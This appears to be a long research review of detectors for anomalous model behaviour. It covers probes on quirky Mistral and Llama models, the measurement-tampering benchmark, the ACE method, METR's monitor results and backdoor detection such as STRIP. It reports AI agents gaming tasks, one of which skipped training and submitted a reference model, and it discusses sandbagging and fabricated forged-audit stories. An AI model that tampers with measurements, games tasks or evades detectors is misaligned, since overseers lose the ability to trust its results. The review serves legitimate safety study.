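The detector uses a linear probe at every layer, trained to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, which are the easiest quarter of the set. For each question, it joins the outputs of all the probes into one list and computes the Mahalanobis distance of that list from its usual values on the same easy questions. A model with 32 layers gives only 32 features, so the covariance matrix is much easier to estimate than one for thousands of activations.

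The detector must distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter of the questions. Mallen and colleagues tried seven kinds of probe and obtained average AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95 over eleven tasks. They left out the population task because the correct answer to all its easy questions is "yes", so a probe could learn nothing from them. Scores did not vary much between the base models.

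One of the two best kinds of probe scored at least 0.99 on hemisphere, sentiment, NLI and all five arithmetic tasks. It did worse on capitals (0.88), SciQ (0.83) and authors (0.79), where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob. Even those three scores are surprisingly high, since such similar behavior leaves little abnormal processing to find.

The perfect scores raise a similar doubt. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while later probes sometimes followed the answer the model gave. Disagreement between layers could therefore reveal Bob's errors. But an AUROC of 1.00 means the detector ranked every one of Bob's questions above every one of Alice's, including sums that both characters reject, so it must have responded to something besides wrong answers.

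Mallen and colleagues ran no output-based or input-based baseline for anomaly detection, so their score of 0.95 can't be compared with one. An obvious input-based baseline would use the name in the prompt.

### Sixteen names of each kind

In one version of the experiment, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned the models on sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" names, so the models could learn which group each name belongs to. The trusted set contains easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones, and it shares no questions with the trusted set. A detector that only looks for names absent from the trusted set would flag every test prompt, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

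EleutherAI expected the two-step detector to cope with the extra names, because a probe for the answer should not be affected by the name, but its performance fell significantly. Johnston and colleagues then ran a plain Mahalanobis detector on the activations of Mistral 7B, with and without the extra names. On every task except modular addition, detection was no better with the extra names, and often much worse. They took this as support for their suspicion that the earlier scores came partly from the names.

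Later scores are not strictly comparable with the original 0.95 because the prompts also changed. EleutherAI used more varied wording, which Mallen and colleagues had tried only as an alternative.

Using new names stops a detector from matching words, but the activations still contain information about the character. A model that changes rules for Bob-like names has to distinguish them from other names, and it presumably represents the result somewhere. A detector might pick up that representation without detecting the faulty rule itself. This could still be useful in practice, since the representation triggers the rule, but it would help less with a model whose abnormal behaviour had no such clear trigger.

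### Results on Mistral 7B

Johnston and colleagues published their results in April 2025, after two progress reports by EleutherAI on the same work. On Mistral 7B, their output-based baseline, the rephrasing score, averaged 0.506, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.850 for the local outlier factor on attribution features.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives AUROCs for scores that combine all layers, with the margin over rephrasing in brackets:

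| Task | Rephrasing | Activations, local outlier factor | Attribution, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.544 | 0.999 (+0.455) | 0.981 (+0.437) |
| Subtraction | 0.496 | 0.999 (+0.503) | 0.974 (+0.478) |
| Multiplication | 0.576 | 0.993 (+0.417) | 0.900 (+0.324) |
| Modular addition | 0.591 | 0.999 (+0.408) | 0.885 (+0.294) |
| Squaring | no result | no result | 0.966 |
| Population | 0.681 | 0.987 (+0.306) | 0.909 (+0.228) |
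| Hemisphere | 0.426 | 0.846 (+0.420) | 0.853 (+0.427) |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.513 (−0.019) | 0.957 (+0.425) |
| SciQ | 0.405 | 0.619 (+0.214) | 0.642 (+0.237) |
| Sentiment | 0.298 | 0.658 (+0.360) | 0.432 (+0.134) |

The activation detector succeeds most clearly on population and the four arithmetic tasks that have a baseline. On these tasks, it ranks almost every anomaly above almost every normal case, while the baseline is at best modestly better than chance.

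#### Tasks where the baseline falls below chance

The detectors' margins over the baseline on hemisphere, SciQ and sentiment are partly due to the baseline scoring worse than chance. On sentiment, a suggested "no" moves the model's answers less for Bob than for Alice. Reversing the baseline's score would give an AUROC of 0.702, higher than either detector's in the table. On SciQ, the reversed score would reach 0.595, within 0.05 of both detectors. The hemisphere margins would shrink to about 0.27 and 0.28 but remain large.

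A defender could not know which tasks need the reversal. A baseline that measured how far each shift is from its usual value on the trusted set would not require this knowledge, but nobody has run one on these tasks.

Even with the better direction on every task, the rephrasing score's average would rise only to 0.59, while the activation detector averages 0.846 on the same nine tasks.

Some other detectors beat the reversed score on sentiment. EleutherAI obtained 0.760 with a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the top principal components of the activations. That variant scored 0.754 on hemisphere, much worse than the full distance, which scored 0.988.

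#### Activations and attribution

NLI is the only task where attribution features pick up something that activations miss. The choice of anomaly score does not explain the gap, since EleutherAI got 0.568 from activations and 0.908 from attribution using the Mahalanobis distance for both. The baseline's score of 0.532 on NLI also understates its usefulness, because it reached 0.899 on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers.

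Attribution has no overall advantage over activations with the same anomaly score. On the nine tasks that both detectors share, attribution averages 0.837 and activations average 0.846. Attribution's overall average is higher, at 0.850, only because it includes squaring, an easy task for which Johnston and colleagues report no activation result on Mistral.

The Mahalanobis average of 0.816 is also uncertain. EleutherAI's first report gives an average of 0.871 for the same kind of detector on the same model. That average covers nine tasks, excluding squaring, and the report lists a combined score for each. The later paper leaves those entries blank and does not explain the lower average. On EleutherAI's numbers, the simplest detector had the highest average score of the online detectors.

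Since activations and attribution succeed on different tasks, combining them might seem promising. EleutherAI tried this with the Mahalanobis distance in two ways:

| Task | Activations alone | Attribution alone | Joined features | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
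| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |

A detector that used activations and attribution effects together performed much like one that used activations alone, and it no longer succeeded on NLI. This may be because each layer has thousands of activations but only a few dozen attribution effects, one for each attention head. Averaging the two scores preserved the success on NLI but lost much of the performance on hemisphere and sentiment. Neither combination beat activations alone on average.

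The attribution features may also have covered the wrong components. In a separate analysis, EleutherAI replaced activations from Alice's prompts with those from otherwise identical Bob prompts. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs in layers 30 and 31 seemed to be important for switching between the characters. The attribution detectors examined attention heads, so they could not have found this connection. The analysis could not be used as a detector because it needs known examples of Bob's behaviour.

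#### The misconception probe

The probe trained to distinguish misconceptions from true statements averaged 0.642. Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea from Anthropic's probes for "sleeper agents", which are models deliberately trained to have a backdoor, and found it much less effective here. The probe did well on population (0.912) and hemisphere (0.842), but was close to chance on NLI and sentiment and below chance on addition.

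The average of 0.642 covers only six tasks. The other three tasks with results have no combined score, but their scores on individual layers average 0.499 for modular addition, 0.497 for multiplication and 0.411 for subtraction. Including these would lower the overall average to about 0.58. A general direction for "false" in the activations is therefore a poor guide to whether this model is following a faulty rule.

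### Offline detection and the fall on Llama

EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and held back Llama 3.1 8B for validation. The Llama results are a better test than the Mistral results because researchers who try many combinations of features and scores on one model will find some that look good by luck.

The next table compares the online Mahalanobis distance with quantum entropy, an offline score. Both use activations and combine all layers. The Mistral figures for the Mahalanobis distance come from EleutherAI's first report, and the rest come from Johnston and colleagues.

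| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Squaring | no result | no result | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
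| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 | No |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 | No |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 | No |
| **Average** | **0.871** | **0.936** | **0.741** | **0.791** | |

#### What the test batch adds

Access to the batch raised the average by 0.065 on Mistral and 0.050 on Llama. The arithmetic scores had almost no room to improve, so most of the gain came from the other tasks. The gain was largest on sentiment, where quantum entropy reached 0.975 on Mistral and clearly beat the reversed rephrasing score.

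EleutherAI points out that offline detection benefits from Bob having a single unusual way of answering, but using the batch does not always beat online detection. Two other offline scores, the likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture, averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, below the 0.871 that EleutherAI reported for the online Mahalanobis distance.

The 0.936 is not directly comparable with the baseline's 0.506, because no one gave an output-based score the same data.

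#### Tasks that Llama never learned

On Llama, the arithmetic scores stayed near 1.0, but most of the others dropped to near chance. EleutherAI checked whether each character's name made the model favour that character's answers, and Llama failed the check on three of the five non-arithmetic tasks (hemisphere, NLI and SciQ). The scores on those three tasks are weak evidence about the detectors, because a detector has no faulty reasoning to find if the model does not follow the faulty rule.

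Further training would probably not have helped, because EleutherAI had already trained each model until its performance on held-out questions began to decline. Llama was less confident than Mistral on these tasks, and it leaned towards the correct answer even in Bob's prompts.

In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers are also "true" in the trusted set but "false" in the test set, so even a normal answer differs from the trusted examples. This may be why several detectors scored below 0.5.

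#### Tasks that the detectors missed

Population and sentiment are real misses, because Llama did learn to treat the characters differently on them. On population, the online Mahalanobis score fell from 1.000 on Mistral to 0.491 on Llama, where the best of ten online detectors reached only 0.581. As on SciQ, the correct answers switch between trusted and test questions, from all "yes" for Alice's easy questions to all "no" for her hard ones. This switch cannot fully explain the low scores on Llama, because it was also present for Mistral, whose anomalies were easy to detect.

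The detectors failed less completely on sentiment. Activation detectors stayed close to chance online, but probe shift with a local outlier factor reached 0.741. On Mistral, the same method scored 0.409, well below the activation detectors. The better features therefore differed between two models of similar size on the same task, so results on Mistral would have led a defender to the wrong detector for Llama.

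Leaving out the tasks that Llama failed to learn reduces the gap between the models but does not close it. On the six remaining tasks with results for both, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.948 on Mistral and 0.833 on Llama. The population and sentiment tasks account for nearly all of the difference.

EleutherAI drew the stronger conclusion that models can develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably catch, because it considered Llama still "unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard. Its own check supports this for population and sentiment, but not for the other three tasks.

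More elaborate features did not help on Llama. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.737 on activations transformed by a normalizing flow and 0.729 on sparse-autoencoder features, close to the 0.741 for raw activations. Counting autoencoder features that were never active on the trusted set gave 0.737. Scoring inputs by their improbability under the flow did much worse, at 0.581. EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved all the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

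Johnston and colleagues describe Llama as the more capable of the two models and suggest that training on more text may make anomalies harder to detect, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Mallen and colleagues had found no significant variation across models that differed in size by a factor of almost thirty, though they used only two character names.

### Comparisons that are missing or unclear

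Johnston and colleagues report the rephrasing score only for Mistral. We therefore can't compare it with the activation detectors on Llama, including the near-perfect ones on arithmetic and the ones that failed. An output-based score might have caught some of what the activation detectors missed on population.

No one tested plain confidence on either model, although it takes the least compute of any baseline. EleutherAI had the necessary data, the log-odds that both models gave to each character's answers. It plotted them and observed that Mistral was unusually often confident and wrong on the non-arithmetic tasks, but it did not turn them into an anomaly score. The rephrasing score is a weak substitute because its one fixed suggestion can hardly shift an answer that is already "no".

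The experiments also lack an input-based baseline. The separate names rule out a simple word search, but the experiments did not test how well a classifier could do with only the text of the prompts.

It is also unclear which tasks belong in the averages. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases where the model had not learned the abnormal behaviour, listing modular addition and authors for Mistral, and SciQ, hemisphere and authors for Llama. However, their Mistral averages include modular addition, and their Llama averages include SciQ and hemisphere. They elsewhere add NLI to the tasks that Llama did not learn, but the averages include NLI too. Capitals is on neither list and has no results. According to EleutherAI's first report, both models began to overfit on capitals and authors before they had learned to treat the names differently.

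For Mistral, removing modular addition hardly changes the comparison. The activation detector's average with the local outlier factor falls from 0.846 to 0.827, and the baseline's from 0.506 to 0.495.

If Mistral did not learn Bob's rule for modular addition, an AUROC of 0.999 on that task cannot come from detecting the rule in use. The detector more likely responded to the kind of name in the prompt, which Mistral could have represented without changing its answers much. The same could be true of the other arithmetic tasks, where the scores are just as high. Settling this would require training a model to recognise the two groups of names while answering correctly for both, then checking whether the detectors still flag prompts.

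EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It reached an AUROC of around 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images.

After the Llama results, EleutherAI wrote that it was "deprioritising work on MAD for the time being" and might return to it with a significantly new approach. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests closer to the intended application. Other groups have continued the work, including Keenan and colleagues, who used functional attribution.

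## Experiments on tampered measurements

People can compare a quirky model's answers with the truth, but an overseer who relies on measurements has no way to check them if someone has tampered with them all. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built the original benchmark for this problem.

Roger and colleagues give a language model a text describing a series of events and train it to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. The detector then looks for signs of tampering in the model's activations. They produced the tampered cases with code templates and other language models, and no model did any tampering of its own.

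### The four datasets

**Diamond in a vault** consists of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, which is a list holding one Diamond object, and then runs code for a "protector" and a "robber". The three measurements check whether the highest shine in the vault is 5, whether the highest hardness is 5, and whether the vault's printed description contains "Diamond". The outcome is good if a Diamond object is still in the list at the end.

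In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass instead of the diamond. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites two of the vault's functions so that they always report a shine of 5 and a diamond in the description. The robber takes the diamond, and all three checks still pass.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for such actions and 76 hard ones. The trusted set uses only the easy templates, which never make the measurements look good when the diamond is gone. The dataset has eight versions, each of which leaves out a random quarter of the hard actions.

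In **Generated stories**, GPT-4 writes about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story describes the AI's plan and stops before the AI carries it out. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and examining the transactions. It also judges whether the money would really be in the account, which serves as the ground truth. In one fake positive, the AI builds a copy of the bank's website and sends the auditor a forged email with the new address.

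A crime in the story is not enough to identify the fakes, because in many untrusted stories the AI earns its money by hacking or forgery, and in some, outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure. All the trusted stories are written in very simple English.

**Text properties** is the most artificial dataset. Each input is a passage and a list of rules such as "if the text has a technical tone, add hopeful anticipation". The last rule adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film, and the outcome is good if that rule's condition holds. A language model rewrites the passage according to the rules, and GPT-4 checks the result for positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. In one fake positive, a patent for an engine part does not meet the last rule's condition, but three other rules add happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a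 reference to an action film.

The **function correctness** task is to determine whether a program does what its description requires. The measurements are the results of five to ten tests, which the model can read in the prompt. An incorrect function can pass these tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines.

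| | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the measurements | Codegen 350M | Pythia 1.4B | MPT 7B | Codegen 2B |
| Training examples | 25,000 per version | 3,825 | 5,313 | 113,560 |
| Trusted examples | 5,000 | about 420 | about 1,330 | about 11,400 |
| Untrusted real positives | 8,000 | about 610 | about 1,060 | about 40,900 |
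| Untrusted fake positives | 2,000 | about 500 | about 110 | about 5,100 |

The validation set for stories has only 675 examples, of which about 108 are real positives and 88 are fake positives, so its AUROCs are less precise than those for diamonds or functions.

Roger and colleagues also removed cases from the diamond validation set where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. Such cases make up half of the generated data. They were removed because an overseer could discourage tampering with either a diamond detector or a tampering detector, and the two would disagree on these cases. The AUROC therefore does not show which kind of detector a technique has produced, or how often it would raise an alarm when someone rigs a sensor but steals nothing.

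### Baselines and ceiling

The scores are AUROCs for ranking real positives above fake ones. The two main baselines are the predictor's own confidence, which is output-based, and the fresh text classifier fine-tuned only on the trusted set.

In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth, so "Is the diamond there?" and "Will the sensors report a diamond?" have the same answers. The text classifier may therefore learn to answer either question. It succeeds only if the first is easier to learn and the untrusted cases are not too different from the trusted ones.

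Roger and colleagues also train a linear probe on the frozen predictor's activations, using the trusted set. The same ambiguity affects the probe, and may affect it more severely, because the predictor's training has already created a direction in the activations that represents "all measurements good".

The experiments include two ceilings, both trained on the true labels, which a real overseer would not have. The first is a probe, whose score shows how well a linear boundary in the predictor's activations can separate real from fake measurements. The second is a whole fine-tuned model, which is a looser ceiling because it can learn features that the predictor never had.

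The benchmark leaves out a powerful input-based baseline, asking a capable language model whether the outcome was good. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that this would solve some of the datasets, and on the stories dataset GPT-4's answer is the true label by definition. They exclude it because their concern is future models that can extract more from the data than people can. Prompting such a model might elicit what people would believe about the diamond instead of what the model has inferred.

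### Why tampering might leave traces

Roger and colleagues give two reasons, both from ARC's work, why tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows but does not reveal.

One reason is that failed tampering leaves inconsistent measurements. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond and a thief hacks only one of them. The two pictures won't match. If an honest plan goes wrong, the diamond disappears from both pictures. Cases of partial tampering could therefore help train a detector to recognize complete tampering from hidden activations.

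This depends on the predictor as well as on the world, because the predictor's activations must represent partial and complete tampering in a similar way. Some kinds of tampering may never leave evidence, even when they fail. And if an outsider attacks the sensors while the AI defends them, evidence of tampering is just as plausible as when the AI attacks them, so using a detector might penalise the AI for a successful defence.

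The other reason is that when someone fakes the measurements, their agreement has a different cause. Christiano's example of the camera and the pressure plate relies on the same idea.

Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot that understands only how the predictor works on trusted cases. The robot examines how the predictor arrived at its first measurement and must deduce the others. For a real positive, it recognizes the computation of whether the diamond is there and infers that the other measurements will be good too. For a fake positive, the robot doesn't recognize the computation, so it can infer nothing. The argument assumes that the predictor computes whether the diamond is there once and uses the result for every measurement. If the predictor uses separate computations for trusted and untrusted cases, the robot won't recognize the computation for real positives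 either.

Both arguments depend on measurements with more than one bit of information. Several sensors provide this, and so does a single video, because a fake video must reproduce the many regularities of a real one. The later post *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* gives the same two reasons and argues that this specific structure might allow techniques that work in a variety of settings.

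### Four techniques

Three of the techniques train a linear probe on the frozen predictor's activations at the last position in the text, where the model predicts whether all the measurements will be good. The fourth continues to train the predictor itself.

#### Probing for evidence of tampering

This technique builds on the idea that failed tampering leaves evidence:

1. Collect the untrusted cases in which some measurements are good and others bad.
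2. Train a probe to distinguish them from the trusted cases, leaving out all other untrusted data.
3. Apply the probe to untrusted cases in which every measurement is good, and treat those that resemble the inconsistent cases as fake.

On diamonds, the probe learns from 5,000 trusted examples and 3,000 inconsistent ones. The inconsistent examples are all untrusted, so they are also harder than the trusted ones. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by difficulty alone, which would not help it tell real positives from fake ones.

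Roger and colleagues tried adding other untrusted data to the examples treated as untampered. Adding cases where all measurements were bad made little difference on diamonds but worked less well on stories. Adding cases where all measurements were good failed because it labels the fake positives as untampered.

#### Dirtiness probing

Dirtiness probing comes closest to ordinary anomaly detection. The probe is trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake ones. Both kinds of untrusted positive differ from the trusted positives, but if the fakes differ more, the probe will assign them a higher probability of being untrusted.

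An ideal classifier of this sort ranks each activation vector by how much more common it is among untrusted positives than among trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison with a likelihood ratio on quirky models. Dirtiness probing is therefore not an online detector either, and it too can flag harmless but unfamiliar activity as tampering.

#### Probing after concept erasure

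Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so information about the measurements cannot separate them. This technique removes that information and then trains a probe on the trusted set to predict whether all measurements are good. Let *d* be the average activation vector of untrusted positives minus that of untrusted negatives (cases with at least one bad measurement), and let *n* be *d* divided by its length. Each activation vector *z* becomes

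*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *n*) *n*

Suppose the activations have just two features, "sensors good" and "diamond present", each equal to 0 or 1. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and a negative is (0, 0). A probe trained on trusted data could use only the sensor feature, which would give real and fake positives the same score.

On the diamond dataset, 80% of the untrusted positives are real, so their average and *d* are both (1, 0.8). Only one direction remains after the erasure. Trusted positives score about 0.16 along it and trusted negatives score 0, so the probe learns that a higher score means good. Untrusted real positives also score about 0.16, but fake positives score −0.62.

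The example also shows that the method needs fake positives, and works better when they are more common relative to real ones. Without any fake positives, *d* would be (1, 1), and the erasure would move real positives and negatives to the same point. With equal numbers of real and fake positives, real ones would score 0.45, which is much easier to distinguish from 0. This fits a result on diamonds, where concept erasure overtook the other probes when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

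#### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to exploit the shared cause of honest measurements. Suppose the predictor separately computes whether the diamond is there and whether there are signs of tampering, then combines the two to predict that all measurements will be good. The technique is intended to weaken the connection from the signs of tampering to that prediction.

The method still trains the predictor on each individual measurement with all the data, but it trains the overall prediction only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases with a bad measurement. (One sentence in the paper reverses the exclusion, but the formula and the appendix both match this version.) Nothing in the remaining data rewards the model for predicting "all good" because of tampering, so it may stop doing that while still predicting "all good" when the diamond is present.

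This will not work if the model derives the overall prediction from the individual ones, because those still depend on tampering. A test on diamonds also gave evidence against the explanation. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 and training only the overall prediction scored 0.90, so continued training on each measurement, which was supposed to keep the two pathways separate, made no useful difference.

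### Results

The table shows which techniques beat the simple baselines:

| | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | Yes | Yes, the best | Yes, the best | No |
| Dirtiness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concept erasure | Yes | Yes | No gain reported | No |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Yes | No | No | No |

For the main versions of the datasets, the paper's text gives exact AUROCs only on diamonds: 0.93 for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues show the baselines' scores in a chart and discuss them in the text without giving numbers. The results therefore establish that the activations helped on three datasets, but how much they improved on the baselines is less clear.

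On stories, the baselines either failed or tended to rank fakes above real positives, while the ceiling was almost perfect. Roger and colleagues were surprised that the simple baselines beat all four techniques on function correctness.

#### How close diamonds come to the ceiling

The paper contradicts itself on how close the four techniques come to the ground truth probe. In the results section, Roger and colleagues write that the techniques beat the baselines but "neither comes close to the performance of the ground truth probe". In their summary table, the same four "come close to matching" it. The discussion agrees with the table and extends the claim to stories, although the results section reports that no technique comes close there either. In the accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they return to the more cautious view that no current technique comes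 close to training on the true labels.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "close" means. A technique with an AUROC of 0.93 misorders 7% of pairs. If the ceiling were 0.99, the gap would be 0.06, but the technique would misorder seven times as many pairs as one at the ceiling.

#### Why two datasets resist

Techniques that read a predictor's activations need a predictor that understands the situation. Roger and colleagues measured this by how well the model predicts individual measurements, and the scores fall in the same order as the techniques' success:

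| | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting individual measurements | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Does failed tampering leave strong evidence? | Yes, but less realistically | Yes | No | No |
| Do honest measurements share a cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Fakes as a share of untrusted positives | 20% | 45% | 9% | 11% |

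An appendix gives 0.82 instead of 0.77 for the same model on function correctness, so small differences in the first row mean little. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores on function correctness mainly to weak prediction. The ceiling on this task was also low, so the information was hard to extract even with the true labels.

The two resistant datasets also lack the evidence that probing for tampering relies on. A function that passes some tests and fails others usually has an unintentional bug. Nearly half of the untrusted functions are of this kind, so the probe learns to recognize buggy programs, or perhaps just programs longer than four lines. The predictor may not compute whether a function is correct. It could check only the lines that each test runs, in which case exclusion fine-tuning would have no shared cause to preserve.

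In the text properties dataset, measurements are often inconsistent by chance. The evidence probe still beat the baselines there, so it does not strictly need strong evidence of failed tampering. Each prompt also names the group of rules it uses, and trusted and untrusted examples use different groups. A probe that compares trusted with untrusted examples can therefore tell them apart by the group name, which does not help separate real from fake measurements.

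The rarity of fake positives in these two datasets is probably a smaller problem, because the evidence and dirtiness probes remained accurate on the diamonds dataset when Roger and colleagues varied the proportions of real and fake positives. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in so many ways that no one can tell how much each weakness contributes.

#### Tests of robustness

Several further tests on diamonds support the main result. The techniques did about as well on programs with actions missing from training, and also after Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. The second result suggests that the model relies more on patterns in the data than on its knowledge of Python. Smaller models that had seen little code did worse, and their scores depended heavily on which actions the training data left out.

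The researchers also showed that an overseer could set a threshold without labels. They modelled the scores of all-positive cases as a mixture of two bell curves, took the lower-scoring curve to be the fakes, and aimed to let 5% of fakes through. The thresholds actually let through 3.8% for the evidence probe and 3.5% for dirtiness. Fakes of several different kinds might form several clusters of scores, which would make a threshold harder to set this way.

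On stories, the evidence and dirtiness probes also worked when the trusted stories were no longer in simple English, and they completely solved an easier version of the task. The evidence probe failed on another version, in which each story states whether the auditor's measurements will conflict and whether the auditor will find signs of tampering. It had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether someone had tampered. In a fake positive the auditor finds nothing, so the probe does not flag it.

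Training an entire model from scratch to recognize evidence of tampering worked much better on that version, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for some variants. This model had the same labels as the probe but read the story instead of the predictor's activations, so using the activations was a disadvantage here. Roger and colleagues suggest that learning to predict measurements had made the predictor attend to what the auditor would find. But on the diamond and text-properties datasets, fine-tuning a whole model worked less well than the probe.

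A stronger output-based baseline might also narrow the gap. The benchmark's output-based baseline uses only the overall prediction, but the predictor gives a probability for each measurement as well. An overseer could use these probabilities to estimate how likely the measurements were to disagree, which would apply the idea behind the evidence probe without reading any activations.

### Later runs on the benchmark

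Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the evidence probe on diamonds and stories. They obtained AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.961, and give the earlier figures as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from random variation in training the measurement predictor, but do not rule out a more substantive cause, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. They also used a slightly smaller model on stories. The increase of 0.10 on stories is larger than many of the differences between detectors in this field, so the original ranking of techniques on stories may not be reliable.

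Their own method, ACE, takes a different approach to the ambiguity in the trusted set. It trains two classifiers together:

1. Both learn to predict the labels of the trusted cases.
2. On untrusted cases, the method finds the inputs that the classifiers are most likely to disagree about.
3. It trains them to disagree more confidently on those inputs and leaves the rest alone.

Ideally, one classifier learns whether the diamond is there and the other learns whether the measurements look good. For tampering, Daniels and colleagues allow the classifiers to disagree in only one way, with one predicting a bad outcome and the other predicting good measurements. This restriction also identifies which classifier tracks the truth.

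The evidence probe was the best method on both diamonds and stories, but ACE came within 0.01 of it on diamonds and beat the simple baselines by a wide margin on stories. ACE uses the text of the untrusted cases but not their measurements, so it is closer to an input-based baseline than to a detector that reads a predictor of tampered measurements. On diamonds, then, the best activation probe has almost no advantage over a stronger text classifier.

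ACE needs a lower limit on how often the two classifiers should disagree. The 10% limit used here helped ACE because it matched the actual share of fake positives in the untrusted data, which an overseer would have to guess. In the other experiments by Daniels and colleagues, ACE did poorly when the limit was above the true rate.

ACE may still be useful where the evidence probe has no inconsistent cases to learn from. An AI that earns rewards for good measurements has an incentive to avoid partial tampering, so such cases may become rare. Roger and colleagues propose producing partial tampering by hand, or training a copy of the model to tamper in a safe environment. They did not test any technique against a model that was trying to evade it.

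A brief search found no published results for the Mahalanobis distance or attribution features on these datasets, although unpublished runs may exist. It is therefore unclear whether the detectors that worked on quirky arithmetic would also separate real from fake diamonds. *cupbearer* (2023), a Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection, would be a natural tool for testing this.

### From the benchmark to real tampering

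Daniels has a more basic objection to the approach. He argues that people cannot build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. If he is right, even a perfect tampering detector would have few uses.

Roger and colleagues are more optimistic. They give the example of an AI that runs a power plant, where the worst everyday failures have concrete effects that are easy to measure, such as hacked electricity meters. They accept that measurements can cover only short-term outcomes that people clearly understand, and that some work does not break down into such outcomes. They suggest this is true of alignment research if people can recognize a finished solution but cannot judge the steps towards it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many important tasks resemble running a power plant.

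Recent AI agents sometimes cheat on tasks without being told to, which makes more realistic tests possible. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research problems, from 21 models. In 103 of the records, a model tried to get around the rules of its task unprompted. One agent was asked to make a training script run faster without changing the result much, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the reference model.

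METR had language models monitor these transcripts, using a prompt that told them what to look for. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this kind of cheating. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs they should have flagged. Access to the agent's written reasoning made little difference, probably because the cheating is visible in the code.

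These monitors use only what the agent reads and writes, so an activation detector would have to improve on 0.96 to justify the extra access. METR's results do not show whether one could. The natural examples are few and not very diverse, and in many of them the agent broke a rule without falsifying a measurement, which would not count as measurement tampering.

Methods that look inside the model may have more to add on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR's best monitor scored 0.91 on it and depended heavily on the written reasoning. Most of the examples came from models that METR had instructed to underperform, and many were obvious. METR expects that some sandbagging leaves no sign in the transcript, in which case only a method that looks inside the model could detect it.

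## Experiments on backdoored image classifiers

Several studies compare detectors that use an image classifier's internals with detectors that use only its outputs, testing both on the same attacks. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to a small share of the training images and relabelling them as one target class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the trained model assigns to that class.

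### STRIP and TeCo

A trigger that works on any image should keep working when the rest of the image changes. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this property to detect triggers. They trained a digit classifier to answer "7" whenever a small square appeared in the bottom-right corner, then blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits. The classifier's answer varied across the blends without the square but was always 7 when the square was present.

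STRIP blends each new image with *N* random clean images, usually 100, and averages the entropy of the model's predictions:

*H*(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ

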